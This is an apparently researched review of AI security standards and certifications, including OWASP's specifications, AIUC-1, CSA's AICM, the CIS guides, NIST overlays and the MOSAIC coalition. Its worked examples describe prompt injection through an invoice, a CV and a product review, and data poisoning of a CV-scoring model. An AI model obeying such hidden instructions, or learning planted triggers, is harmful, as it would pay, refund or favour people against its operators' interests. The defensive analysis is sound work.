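Michael Bargury of Zenity coordinates work on the Agent Control Standard with his colleague Rock Lambros, who also co-led the LLM Top 10. The launch announcement of 27 May 2026 promises that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the specification. The MIT open-source licence and the donation to OWASP make that promise more credible, though Zenity still stands to gain from a market for guardians.

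There is little evidence of use. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, writes that Pillar Security, a founding contributor, is adopting ACS across its platform. Joch's *AOS Conformance* page describes the agent software as a "faithful AOS implementation", a claim about ACS's sister specification. Both are suppliers' descriptions of their own products. A roadmap on a copy of the Agent Control Standard project page also suggests that the work is at an early stage. It lists documentation and definitions for version 0.1, a sample guardian for version 1, and an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" only for version 3.

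Other specifications overlap with much of OWASP's standard. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, is built around a portable file of policy settings. CSA's charity, the CSAI Foundation, has taken over Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which the compliance company Vanta contributed. AARM sets out what a control system must do, including stopping an action before it runs and keeping tamper-evident receipts. It may complement OWASP's standard more than compete with it, because OWASP's draft includes data-origin labels partly to support AARM-style rules.

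### AIUC-1, a certification for agents

AIUC is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers have a history of making new technology safer, and gave Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company and car crash tests as examples. He said that independent bodies run the crash tests, rather than carmakers such as Toyota.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who also teaches at SANS, describes the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Once a year, an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Schellman was the first auditor to be accredited. AIUC itself does the technical testing every quarter. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests check for problems such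 as data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.

Since 30 June 2026, companies listed in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing. The trustmark makes a company's AIUC-1 certificate easier to find, but CSA doesn't repeat the tests. CSA (2026) also lists itself among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, so it is recognising a standard that it helped to write.

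#### Testing an agent and auditing its documents

AIUC-1's tests can find failures that an audit of documents would miss. Suppose the invoice agent's owner requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000 to a new account. An auditor of documents reads the rule, confirms the setting and finds an approval behind every large payment in a sample. A tester sends the agent an invoice for $20,000 with a hidden instruction to pay it in five parts of $4,000. If the agent obeys, it pays the full $20,000 without approval, because each payment is below the rule's limit.

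Tests still miss weaknesses in how a company is run, such as in who can raise the limit. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a supplier with AIUC-1 also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. AIUC-1 itself relies on both tests and documents, and documents alone can satisfy some of its controls on safety and society.

Passing every test also doesn't rule out successful attacks. AIUC-1 certification of the voice-agent company ElevenLabs involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If 5,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate for that mix of attacks would be below about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to 60 successes in 100,000 attempts. Real attackers may succeed much more often, because they learn from failed attempts and change their methods.

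Quarterly tests are frequent for a certification, but a developer who updates an agent weekly will release about 13 versions between tests. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and recommends asking for the latest quarterly results.

#### Insurance and independence

Certification makes a company eligible for AIUC's insurance, as it did for ElevenLabs. This gives AIUC a reason to test properly, because it loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. That incentive depends partly on how much of the risk AIUC keeps, which losses the policy excludes and how many certified companies buy a policy, since AIUC risks only its reputation on a certified agent without insurance.

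Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is fair as a warning, but the agencies didn't insure the bonds they rated, whereas AIUC insures agents.

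The supplier's control over the scope of certification is a more practical problem. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. It could certify a cautious assistant that answers questions and sell a different one that makes payments. Buyers should compare the agent, tools and model version in the report with the product they intend to use.

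AIUC has since gained a partner with more authority in auditing, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which publishes SOC 2. In October 2026 the two joined to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The partnership partly addresses Zeltser's earlier criticism that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone, but AIUC still has a commercial interest in the result.

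Companies already use the certificate in their marketing. In November 2026 BlackLine, which makes accounting software, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one, as Bramwell reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence of security, and customers would learn more from the scope of the audit and the test results.

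### The SAFE guidelines and the catastrophic risk annex

The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose participants include Nvidia and Cisco, applies the open-source model to AI defence. It introduced its SAFE guidelines and a set of open agent-security tools at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, recommends them to IT leaders for inspectable tools, lower token costs and a clear roadmap. Only the first of these benefits bears directly on security, because outsiders can look for flaws in open code, though they may not do so.

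CSA's Catastrophic Risk Annex would extend the AICM and STAR for AI to much larger dangers, such as loss of human oversight, uncontrolled AI behaviour, and irreversible harm to society. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reports that CSA announced the annex on 29 April 2026 without any control text. CSA plans to identify the AICM controls that already apply, write new ones for the gaps, and define the evidence and test criteria that an independent assessor would use.

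CSA planned to turn catastrophic scenarios into auditable controls by September 2026, before a validation phase that runs until the end of the year. Pilot assessments and assessor training are scheduled for the first half of 2027. The first public registry entries and a report on the state of such controls should follow in the second half.

CSA wants controls that assessors can test in systems already in use. This is feasible for some controls. For example, an assessor could give a company an unannounced order to halt all its agents, time how long it takes and check whether any keep running. It is much harder to test how a system would behave in a catastrophe that has never happened, and stopping a cooperative agent in a drill doesn't show that the same mechanism would stop an agent that was trying to circumvent it.

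## What AI standards take from older application security standards

Many AI security documents build on standards that companies were using before language models became common. A company that follows the older standard has less to learn, provided that the older measures still work on AI systems. The AI documents borrow in different ways:

| Older standard | AI document | What the AI document takes from it |
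|---|---|---|
| Cloud Controls Matrix 4.1 | AI Controls Matrix (AICM) 1.1 | All the controls, with AI controls added |
| Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) | AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 | The format and the three levels, with newly written requirements |
| CIS Controls 8.1 | Three companion guides | The controls themselves, interpreted for AI |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Control overlays, unfinished | Selected controls, with notes on applying them to AI |
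| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Cyber AI Profile, in draft | The framework's general security goals |

### The AI Controls Matrix

A company that already meets the Cloud Controls Matrix can extend its existing work to the AICM. At least 13 of the AICM's 247 controls are new, because they belong to a Model Security domain that the older matrix lacks. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also added controls such as AIS-15, on separating instructions from data, to existing domains, but Bregkou doesn't give a total for these.

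Her comparison with AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, gives a better idea of how much of the AICM is ordinary security. AIUC-1 has no counterpart to 104 of the AICM's controls, 97 of them because it leaves general matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. At least 39% of the AICM is therefore general enterprise security. The true share is probably much larger, because AIUC-1 also covers some traditional security subjects, such as identity management.

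Open Security Architecture links each of the 13 controls in version 1.0.3 of the new Model Security domain to at least one control in SP 800-53, but some of the links are loose. It links MDS-07, which is model hardening in version 1.1, to access enforcement, least privilege and restrictions on changes. Those measures can stop an intruder from replacing the model, but they don't make the model harder to fool.

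### The AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's AISVS, which the AI Exchange recommends for audits, takes its form from ASVS. Both consist of numbered requirements that a tester can check. OWASP lists 1.0 as the latest stable version, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters and three levels:

- Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in live use.
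- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks.

Some sources give other counts of the AISVS requirements. *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026), a report by the security vendor Xygeni from the conference where OWASP released the standard on 24 June, gives 514 requirements in 14 chapters. OWASP's (2026) abstract for a talk at the same conference gives more than 400. These figures probably describe a longer draft that OWASP shortened before the release, so a supplier who claims to meet AISVS should name the version.

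AISVS leaves ordinary application security to ASVS. OWASP's preface (*序文*) to a pre-release text, published on a Japanese translation site, excludes topics such as SQL injection and session management (keeping track of who is logged in). A product could therefore meet every AISVS requirement and still have an SQL injection flaw. OWASP wants organisations to apply both standards.

OWASP's *口絵*, the introductory page of the same text, describes every requirement as developed "from the ground up" for AI threats. AISVS has chapters on newer subjects such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and adversarial robustness, but also many on familiar ones, such as access control, infrastructure, supply chains and logging. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, for instance, is to verify that an agent's credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". Security teams have long rotated credentials for the accounts that ordinary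 programs use.

### The CIS companion guides

On 20 April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) released three guides that apply its existing controls to language models, agents and MCP, instead of writing a new standard (CIS, 2026). It wrote the guides with two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence.

Many of the existing safeguards carry over directly, according to CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026). They include asset management, secure configuration, identity, logging and supplier governance. CIS also identifies areas that need explicit controls of their own:

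- changes to prompts and guardrails
- limits on what may enter the model's context
- the provenance of models and datasets
- ways to contain an AI system that behaves unexpectedly.

Change control is one older measure that needs a wider scope for AI. Companies usually review code changes before release. But an employee may be able to change an assistant's behaviour by editing its prompt in a web form, and an outside provider may update the model without the company doing anything. A review process that covers only code would miss both changes.

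The agent guide covers planning and tool use. The MCP guide concentrates on access to tools, records of MCP traffic, and non-human identities, which are the keys and accounts that programs use to log in. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* describes Astrix as a specialist in non-human identities and Cequence as a specialist in API security. Both companies therefore benefit from the guides' emphasis, but that emphasis is also sensible because an agent can do little damage without credentials. In July, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet for assigning and tracking the work across models, agents and MCP components.

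### NIST's overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

An overlay adjusts a general control catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans a series of overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes them as adapting existing federal standards to AI's unique vulnerabilities.

NIST (2026) demonstrated the method in a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that predict or classify. NIST starts with a list of known attacks on AI and finds the SP 800-53 controls that address them. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have under NIST's standard set for systems of moderate importance, and writes notes on applying the selected controls to AI.

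NIST's outline works through 11 controls as examples and doesn't change the wording of any requirement. It adds an explanation to each, and for vulnerability scanning it also suggests when to scan, for instance after a significant change to the model. The explanation for least privilege extends it to training pipelines and AI agents. Five of the 11 controls belong to the moderate set. The other six would be extra work for many organisations, but they already exist in the catalogue.

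This is good evidence that old controls can cover much of AI security, though predictive AI is probably the easier case because a model that predicts when a machine will break down, for example, doesn't take instructions in English. NIST also asked reviewers whether to add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it hasn't concluded that the old catalogue is sufficient.

The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to between April and June 2026 and planned final versions for 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline.

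The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. Its subject hasn't changed, but anyone looking for its documents needs to search for both names.

The Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, is broader and less specific. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, which sets out what a security programme should achieve, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions in April and May.

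*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants raised the need for consistent terms and asked how to keep the profile stable over time. The profile's name has since changed again, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Companies can use the draft for planning, but neither the draft nor the overlays are ready to be cited as finished requirements.

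### SQL injection and prompt injection

The largest technical break with older standards is easiest to see in two attacks with similar names. Suppose a recruitment company lets its staff search a database of applicants by name. The program inserts whatever they type into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Smith'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` in place of Smith, and the query becomes:

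`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

The second condition is always true, so the database returns every applicant. The attacker supplied data, and the database treated part of it as an instruction.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database the query with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever is supplied as a name, so if the attacker tries the same trick, it looks for an applicant called `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

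Now suppose the company uses a language model to score applicants' CVs. In an example from David C, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer has no equivalent of the placeholder, because the model receives the company's instructions and the CV in one stream. Labels and training make the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

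Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C, who works at the Centre, now considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable, so they should limit what it can do. He recommends a simple rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model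 that has read an applicant's CV could then do only what the applicant may do, which wouldn't include opening other people's files. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

NIST's outline shows how an old control can stop working when the technology changes. One of its two example systems also screens CVs, but with predictive AI. NIST advises checking the input for system commands, much as companies detect SQL injection. That is reasonable for a classifier, because a command in a CV is dangerous mainly if some other program runs it. If the company replaced the classifier with a language model, the filter would have to catch sentences such as "This candidate meets every requirement", which an attacker can reword endlessly and which are dangerous only because of how the model might respond.

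### Pass-or-fail requirements

According to its preface, AISVS contains requirements that a tester can check objectively. This is straightforward for SQL injection. A reviewer finds every place where the program builds a query and checks that it uses parameters for the values. Table and column names can't be parameters, so the program should choose them from a fixed list, which the reviewer can also check. The program fails if any query is unsafe, and the developer knows how to fix it.

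According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, AISVS also requires products to screen the responses of MCP tools for prompt injection before they reach the model. As with the input filter in a STAR attestation, an auditor can confirm that the screen is running but not that it recognises every attack. If a product passes the audit with a screen that misses 2% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. A requirement to block every attack would be more meaningful, but no product could be shown to meet it.

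The wording of a requirement can make it easy to test without making it a strong protection. OWASP's pre-release chapter *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)* requires filters that block any response repeating the system prompt word for word. A simple text comparison can do that, but the model could still reveal the same instructions in a paraphrase or translation.

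The draft also requires the application to prevent the model's output from triggering automatic requests, such as loading an image from an attacker's server. This requirement is useful, and an auditor can test it properly because ordinary software, not the model, controls whether the image loads.

The same approach works for the recruitment company. An auditor can check whether the model's account is able to invite a candidate to interview without a recruiter's approval, but can't certify that the model will ignore every hidden sentence in a CV. A pass on the approval check would be about as reliable as a pass on a check for SQL injection. Requiring approval wouldn't stop a hidden sentence from raising the candidate's score, though, and the recruiter may trust that score.

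### How much of AI security is new

The documents largely support the view that AI security is mostly ordinary security. CSA kept its whole cloud matrix, CIS kept its controls, and NIST has so far added explanations without rewriting requirements. An AI system is also software that runs on servers, stores files and uses accounts. A company that neglects to secure these because it is worried about exotic attacks on the model has its priorities wrong.

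The opposing argument is that older catalogues were written for security failures caused by a flaw that somebody can find and repair, such as an unsafe query or an open port. A language model can leak a file even when all the code works as its developer intended. OWASP gives a similar reason for writing AISVS in the standard's preface, which lists prompt injection, poisoned training data and model extraction among the risks that traditional standards "were not designed to address".

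Both arguments can be right, because one is about the controls companies need and the other is about the failures that remain once companies have those controls. Which argument is stronger depends on the control.

#### Access to model weights

A model's weights (its parameters) are a file that a company can protect like any other valuable file, and nearly all of the measures described here are ordinary security. NIST's note on least privilege recommends separate identities for training pipelines and for the services that run the model, each with access only to the files it needs. RAND also recommends a software interface between users and the weights, so that people can use the model but not copy it. An auditor can list every account that can read the file and ask why each one needs access.

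It covers much less of theft by copying, in which the thief trains a new model on the original model's answers without ever accessing the file. Rate limits slow this down, but a patient thief may be hard to tell from a busy customer. RAND also lists the more drastic option of replacing the deployed model with a less capable one, which reduces the value of what a thief can take but gives customers a worse product.

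#### Output encoding

Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning so that a browser displays text instead of running it. If a model writes `<script>`, the application sends `&lt;script&gt;`, and the user sees the tag as text. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in OWASP's Top 10, recommends treating the model like any other user and refers developers to ASVS for the details. AI standards take this control almost entirely from older application security standards. It works equally well whether the model made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it.

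OWASP also recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve a model's output. This works if the model supplies a value, such as an applicant's name. But many products let users ask questions in English and have the model write the whole query. Parameters can't make that output safe, because it is the instruction itself. The recruitment company would have to restrict the database account instead, for example to reading only the records that the user may see.

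Encoding also doesn't check whether the text is true. A summary containing a made-up criminal record for an applicant has no dangerous characters, so it passes through unchanged. RAND recommends checking the format of outputs with ordinary code, which would catch a score of 700 on a scale of 0 to 100 but not a score of 95 that should have been 40.

#### Training-data provenance

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. The tools for tracking it are mostly old. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends hashes, digital signatures and comparison with other sources, and lists a bill of materials for machine learning. RAND's control list includes reviewing every change to a training dataset. NIST proposes including SP 800-53's existing provenance control, SR-04, in its overlay for predictive AI. These measures are easy to audit and work well against an intruder who alters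 a dataset after the company has collected it.

Hashes and signatures are much weaker protection if the data was harmful from the start. They can show that a file is unchanged and who signed it, but not that its contents are safe to train a model on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk at several stages, beginning with collection.

In NIST's recruitment example, the company updates its model based on how interviews and hires turn out. Suppose a dishonest recruitment agency puts the same unusual phrase in the CVs of its strongest candidates. These candidates do well at interview, and the model learns to associate the phrase with success. The agency then adds it to the CVs of weak candidates, who get high scores. Even a perfect provenance record would contain no sign of this attack, because every CV is authentic, the interview results are correct,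 and nobody has broken into anything.

To find the problem, the company would have to test the model itself, for example by scoring the same CV with and without particular phrases. That is difficult if it doesn't know which phrase to test. The provenance record becomes useful once the company knows the phrase, because the company can then trace it to the agency, remove the affected CVs and retrain the model.

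## One AI assistant checked against four frameworks

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant. It searches company documents such as the returns policy, opens customers' records and issues refunds. Another company hosts the language model, and the shop's own team wrote the rest of the software. The team checks the assistant against the SANS guidelines, OWASP's two Top 10 lists and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM). This table contains only the items that matter most:

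| Framework | Items that apply | What the team must do | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS guidelines 1.3 | Access controls outside the model; function scope; human oversight; monitoring; AI bill of materials | Restrict access in the database, allow only listed functions, send high-stakes refunds to an employee, log by default | No set test; the team could show the complete log of one refund |
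| LLM Top 10 2026 | LLM01 prompt injection; LLM02 information disclosure; LLM03 excessive agency; LLM04 supply chain; LLM07 misinformation | Open records with the customer's own rights; check claims about the returns policy before acting on them | No set test; the team could log in as one customer and try to get another's record |
| Agentic Top 10 | ASI01 goal hijack; ASI02 tool misuse; ASI03 privilege abuse; ASI04 supply chain; ASI09 trust exploitation | Limit the assistant's autonomy, authorise each refund outside the model, give approvers independent facts | No set test; the team could hide an instruction in a document and see whether a refund goes out |
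| AICM 1.1 | IAM-05 least privilege; AIS-15 separating instructions from data; STA-09 service bill of materials; SEF-04 AI incident-response testing | Implement each control and document who is responsible for it | Evidence an auditor can inspect: account permissions, prompt templates, attack results, the bill of materials, a record of the last incident exercise |

### Securing a refund

The team starts with permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes two common mistakes. One is a tool that only needs to read a database but uses an account that can also change and delete records. The other is a tool that works for one user but logs in with an account that can open everybody's files. The shop's lookup tool should therefore be read-only and limited to the logged-in customer's data.

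The refund tool is harder to restrict because it has to move money. The OWASP GenAI Security Project advises developers to put authorisation in the system that carries out the action, and not to let the model decide what is allowed. In the shop, that is the payment system. Before each refund, it could use ordinary code to check that:

1. the order belongs to the customer who is logged in
2. the order is still within the 30-day return period
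3. all refunds on the order, including this one, add up to no more than the customer paid
4. an employee has approved the refund if that total is above $100.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, and the assistant retrieves the review and tries to refund every order in the database. The payment system rejects the requests for other customers' orders, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction. A tester can verify each check in a few minutes. All four frameworks support this design, but none specifies the $100 limit.

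The checks don't stop every fraud. A customer can say that a $60 lamp arrived broken, keep it and get a refund, because the order is genuine and the amount is below the limit. The shop could wait for the lamp to be returned before refunding the customer, but honest customers would then wait longer for their money. Following a security framework doesn't settle that business decision.

Abugharbia and colleagues advise against giving one agent several tools, but this assistant has three: document search, record lookup and refunds. The team could split it into one agent that reads documents and another that issues refunds. The two agents would then have to exchange messages, which raises another risk on the agentic list, insecure communication between agents. If the team splits the assistant, the first agent should send only an order number and an amount, and the payment system should still run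 its four checks.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

The four frameworks share least privilege, supply-chain checks, logging and human approval for risky actions, so the team can reuse much of its work across them. A log that links the customer's message, the documents retrieved, the refund request and the employee's approval would be useful evidence under any of them.

The frameworks differ more in scope. The assistant drafts answers and also takes actions, such as paying refunds, so the team needs both OWASP lists. The AICM is much broader and includes controls on buildings, staff and business continuity that a small team may find excessive. Some of these controls still matter here, because an engineer who leaves the shop but keeps a working login could change the refund limit without sending the assistant a prompt.

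Only the AICM has procedures for an auditor, though it doesn't specify an acceptable rate of successful attacks. It also divides responsibility most clearly. The shop is an application provider because it built the assistant, and an AI customer because it uses somebody else's model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommend reviewing independent assessments, so the team should ask the model's host for its audit reports. The SANS guidance covers the host mainly through the contract.

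The frameworks also differ on whether misinformation is a security risk. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period is 90 days and issues a refund on day 60. The shop loses money even though no one attacked it. The LLM Top 10 has an entry for misinformation. The agentic list has no separate entry, although TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts as a cause of tool misuse. Abugharbia and colleagues mention hallucinations only to say that document retrieval helps limit them, but their advice to escalate uncertain decisions to a person would help here. The AICM addresses the problem through quality control, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* call for policies on testing, validating and monitoring AI features.

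The team doesn't have to settle this argument for refunds, because the payment system's check on the return period stops an honest mistake as well as an attack. The argument matters more for answers that don't lead to a refund. If the assistant wrongly says that a bunk bed is safe for a two-year-old, no permission check will catch the error, and a team that followed only the SANS guidelines might never test for it.

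A small team would probably do best to find its risks with the two OWASP lists and then select the AICM controls that address them. SANS's 18-page document is a good introduction for colleagues who won't read the OWASP lists or the AICM.

### How much the AICM overlaps with other frameworks

The shop may also have to satisfy a regulator or a large customer that uses another framework. CSA compared each of the AICM's 247 controls with five other sets of requirements, and Bregkou published the results:

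| Compared with | CSA's rating | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, the German cybersecurity agency's criteria for AI cloud services | Highest | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | High | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | Lower | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

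"No gap" means that the other document fully covers an AICM control, and "full gap" means that the control has no counterpart there. The figures show only how much of the AICM each document covers. A company that already meets AIC4 has covered most of the AICM, but the 85% doesn't show how much of AIC4 a company covers by meeting the AICM. Similarly, any duties in the AI Act that CSA left out of its matrix would not change the Act's row.

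Companies are likely to use the table in the wrong direction. Bregkou recommends the AICM to organisations that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It may well help them, but to know what they would still have to do, they need a comparison that starts from the ISO requirements, and her article has no figures for that.

A gap is not necessarily a fault. The NIST documents, for example, cover risk management and leave data centres and encryption keys to other publications, such as SP 800-53. The percentages also weight every control equally, so synchronising clocks counts as much as separating instructions from data.

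CSA's ratings are harder to defend than its counts. AIUC-1 gets the same "High" rating as ISO/IEC 42001 with less than half as many full matches. Bregkou justifies this partly by the 97 controls AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. Without them, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of 150 controls, or 47%, still below ISO's 59%. She also describes NIST's gaps as deliberate, yet NIST gets the lowest rating. CSA contributed to AIUC-1, so it has an interest in the two looking compatible. AIUC-1 does better on subjects specific to AI, which may be a good technical reason for its rating, but the counts are safer to rely on.

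The seven other gaps in AIUC-1 include AIS-15, the bill of materials, and incident-response testing, which are all in the shop's table. Even these gaps are weak evidence of how well AIUC-1 would protect the shop, because AIUC attacks agents to see whether they leak data or misuse tools, which are common results of prompt injection. The comparison shows that AIUC-1 has no control worded like AIS-15, but it doesn't measure which of the two would catch more attacks.

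CSA has a reason to find gaps in other frameworks, because each gap makes its own matrix look more complete. It chose the controls, judged the matches and sells a programme based on the result. The comparison would be more convincing if two outside reviewers classified the same controls separately and reported how often they agreed.

### OWASP's larger mapping

CSA starts with controls and looks for their counterparts in other frameworks, whereas OWASP starts with vulnerabilities. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. It covers data security as well as language models and agents, and is far larger than the appendix to the LLM Top 10.

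The shop's team could look up excessive agency and find the related controls in whichever framework its customers use, which would save days of reading. The team would still have to judge whether those controls are enough, because a link to a control on least privilege is equally valid whether the refund limit is $100 or $100,000.

The mapping's size also makes it hard to maintain. Its 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 combinations, and some will change whenever a publisher revises or renumbers its controls, as CSA did in 2026. A team should check each link against the framework's current version before putting it in an audit report.

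### MOSAIC

In April 2026 several of the publishers agreed to coordinate their work. They formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) on 21 April at an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, near Washington, which the OWASP AI Exchange organised with SANS. The members are:

- OWASP's AI Exchange and GenAI Security Project
- SANS
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- NIST
- the Center for Internet Security
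- the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group.

MOSAIC leaves its members fully independent and avoids new committees where it can. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists its first steps as a shared platform for exchanging plans, common definitions of words such as "safety" and "risk", and rules for admitting members. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* adds a standard "initiative card" for describing each project and sets AI agent identity as the first joint topic, with NIST as convenor. The members were to agree on a charter by 1 August 2026.

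Rob van der Veer, the founder of the AI Exchange, said in SANS's announcement that the job "is not to build another framework". But the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) says the group will publish "clear, practical best practices", which could easily become another framework.

Coordination also involved some competition. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) asked OWASP's board to speed up approval of an online repository, explaining that he didn't want another member to start one first. He called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". He wrote that MOSAIC would at best achieve "one voice" in the field and at worst be a map of a few initiatives and a list of issues to align on, which he also considered a good result.

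#### The OpenCRE taxonomy

The most concrete product so far is the AI Exchange's shared taxonomy, which links terms and controls across the members' standards. It runs on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that van der Veer helped found. OpenCRE connects each standard to a common set of requirements, so a reader can start from a control in one standard and find the matching control in another.

Linking each framework to a common list takes much less work than comparing every pair. Twenty-five frameworks would need 25 sets of links instead of 300 comparisons (25 × 24 ÷ 2). However, the matches are looser. SANS's advice to log tool calls and an AICM logging control could both link to one requirement called "logging", although only the AICM gives an auditor a procedure to follow.

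The taxonomy was already available in beta when SANS announced MOSAIC, so it is more a contribution to the group than a result of it.

#### Progress since April

By June 2026 MOSAIC had a website, a contributor guide and a public OWASP repository. The repository had no releases, though a coordination group could do useful work without them. There is no clear public sign that the members have since adopted the charter or published the shared definitions.

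New guidance has kept appearing. On 4 August, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance, which is not one of MOSAIC's founders, had proposed its own guidelines. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026), published the same month, counts at least six AI security efforts that started between April and August.

Zenity's map covers 18 initiatives, seven of which work on agent security, with "no visible coordination between most of them". Zenity calls for a lightweight body to track who is doing what, which is close to how MOSAIC describes itself. Four of the seven, CoSAI, OWASP, CSA and NIST, have been in MOSAIC since April. Either Zenity overlooked the group or its work on agents has been too quiet for outsiders to notice, and neither is a good sign for a project meant to reduce confusion.

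### Whether there are too many frameworks

Rob T. Lee of SANS says that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. In its MOSAIC announcement, the SANS Institute argues that fragmentation leads to "real incidents". It cites its own workforce research, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. These figures concern skills, which SANS sells training to improve, and don't show that conflicting guidance caused any breaches.

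For the shop, the frameworks rarely contradict each other. The main conflict is the advice against several tools, which the team can work around. Repetition is a bigger problem, because the team reads about least privilege four times and may have to document the same database account in four formats. OWASP's repository describes a worse outcome, in which teams give up and "rely on hope". That seems plausible for a small company facing 247 controls, but OWASP gives no figures for how often it happens.

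Several frameworks are worth keeping because a developer choosing permissions and an auditor checking them need different documents, and a merged version would probably suit neither. Separate publishers can also expose each other's mistakes, as the AI Exchange's warning about defensive distillation does with an error in CSA's auditing guidelines. If both bodies had copied one agreed text, that error could have appeared in both documents.

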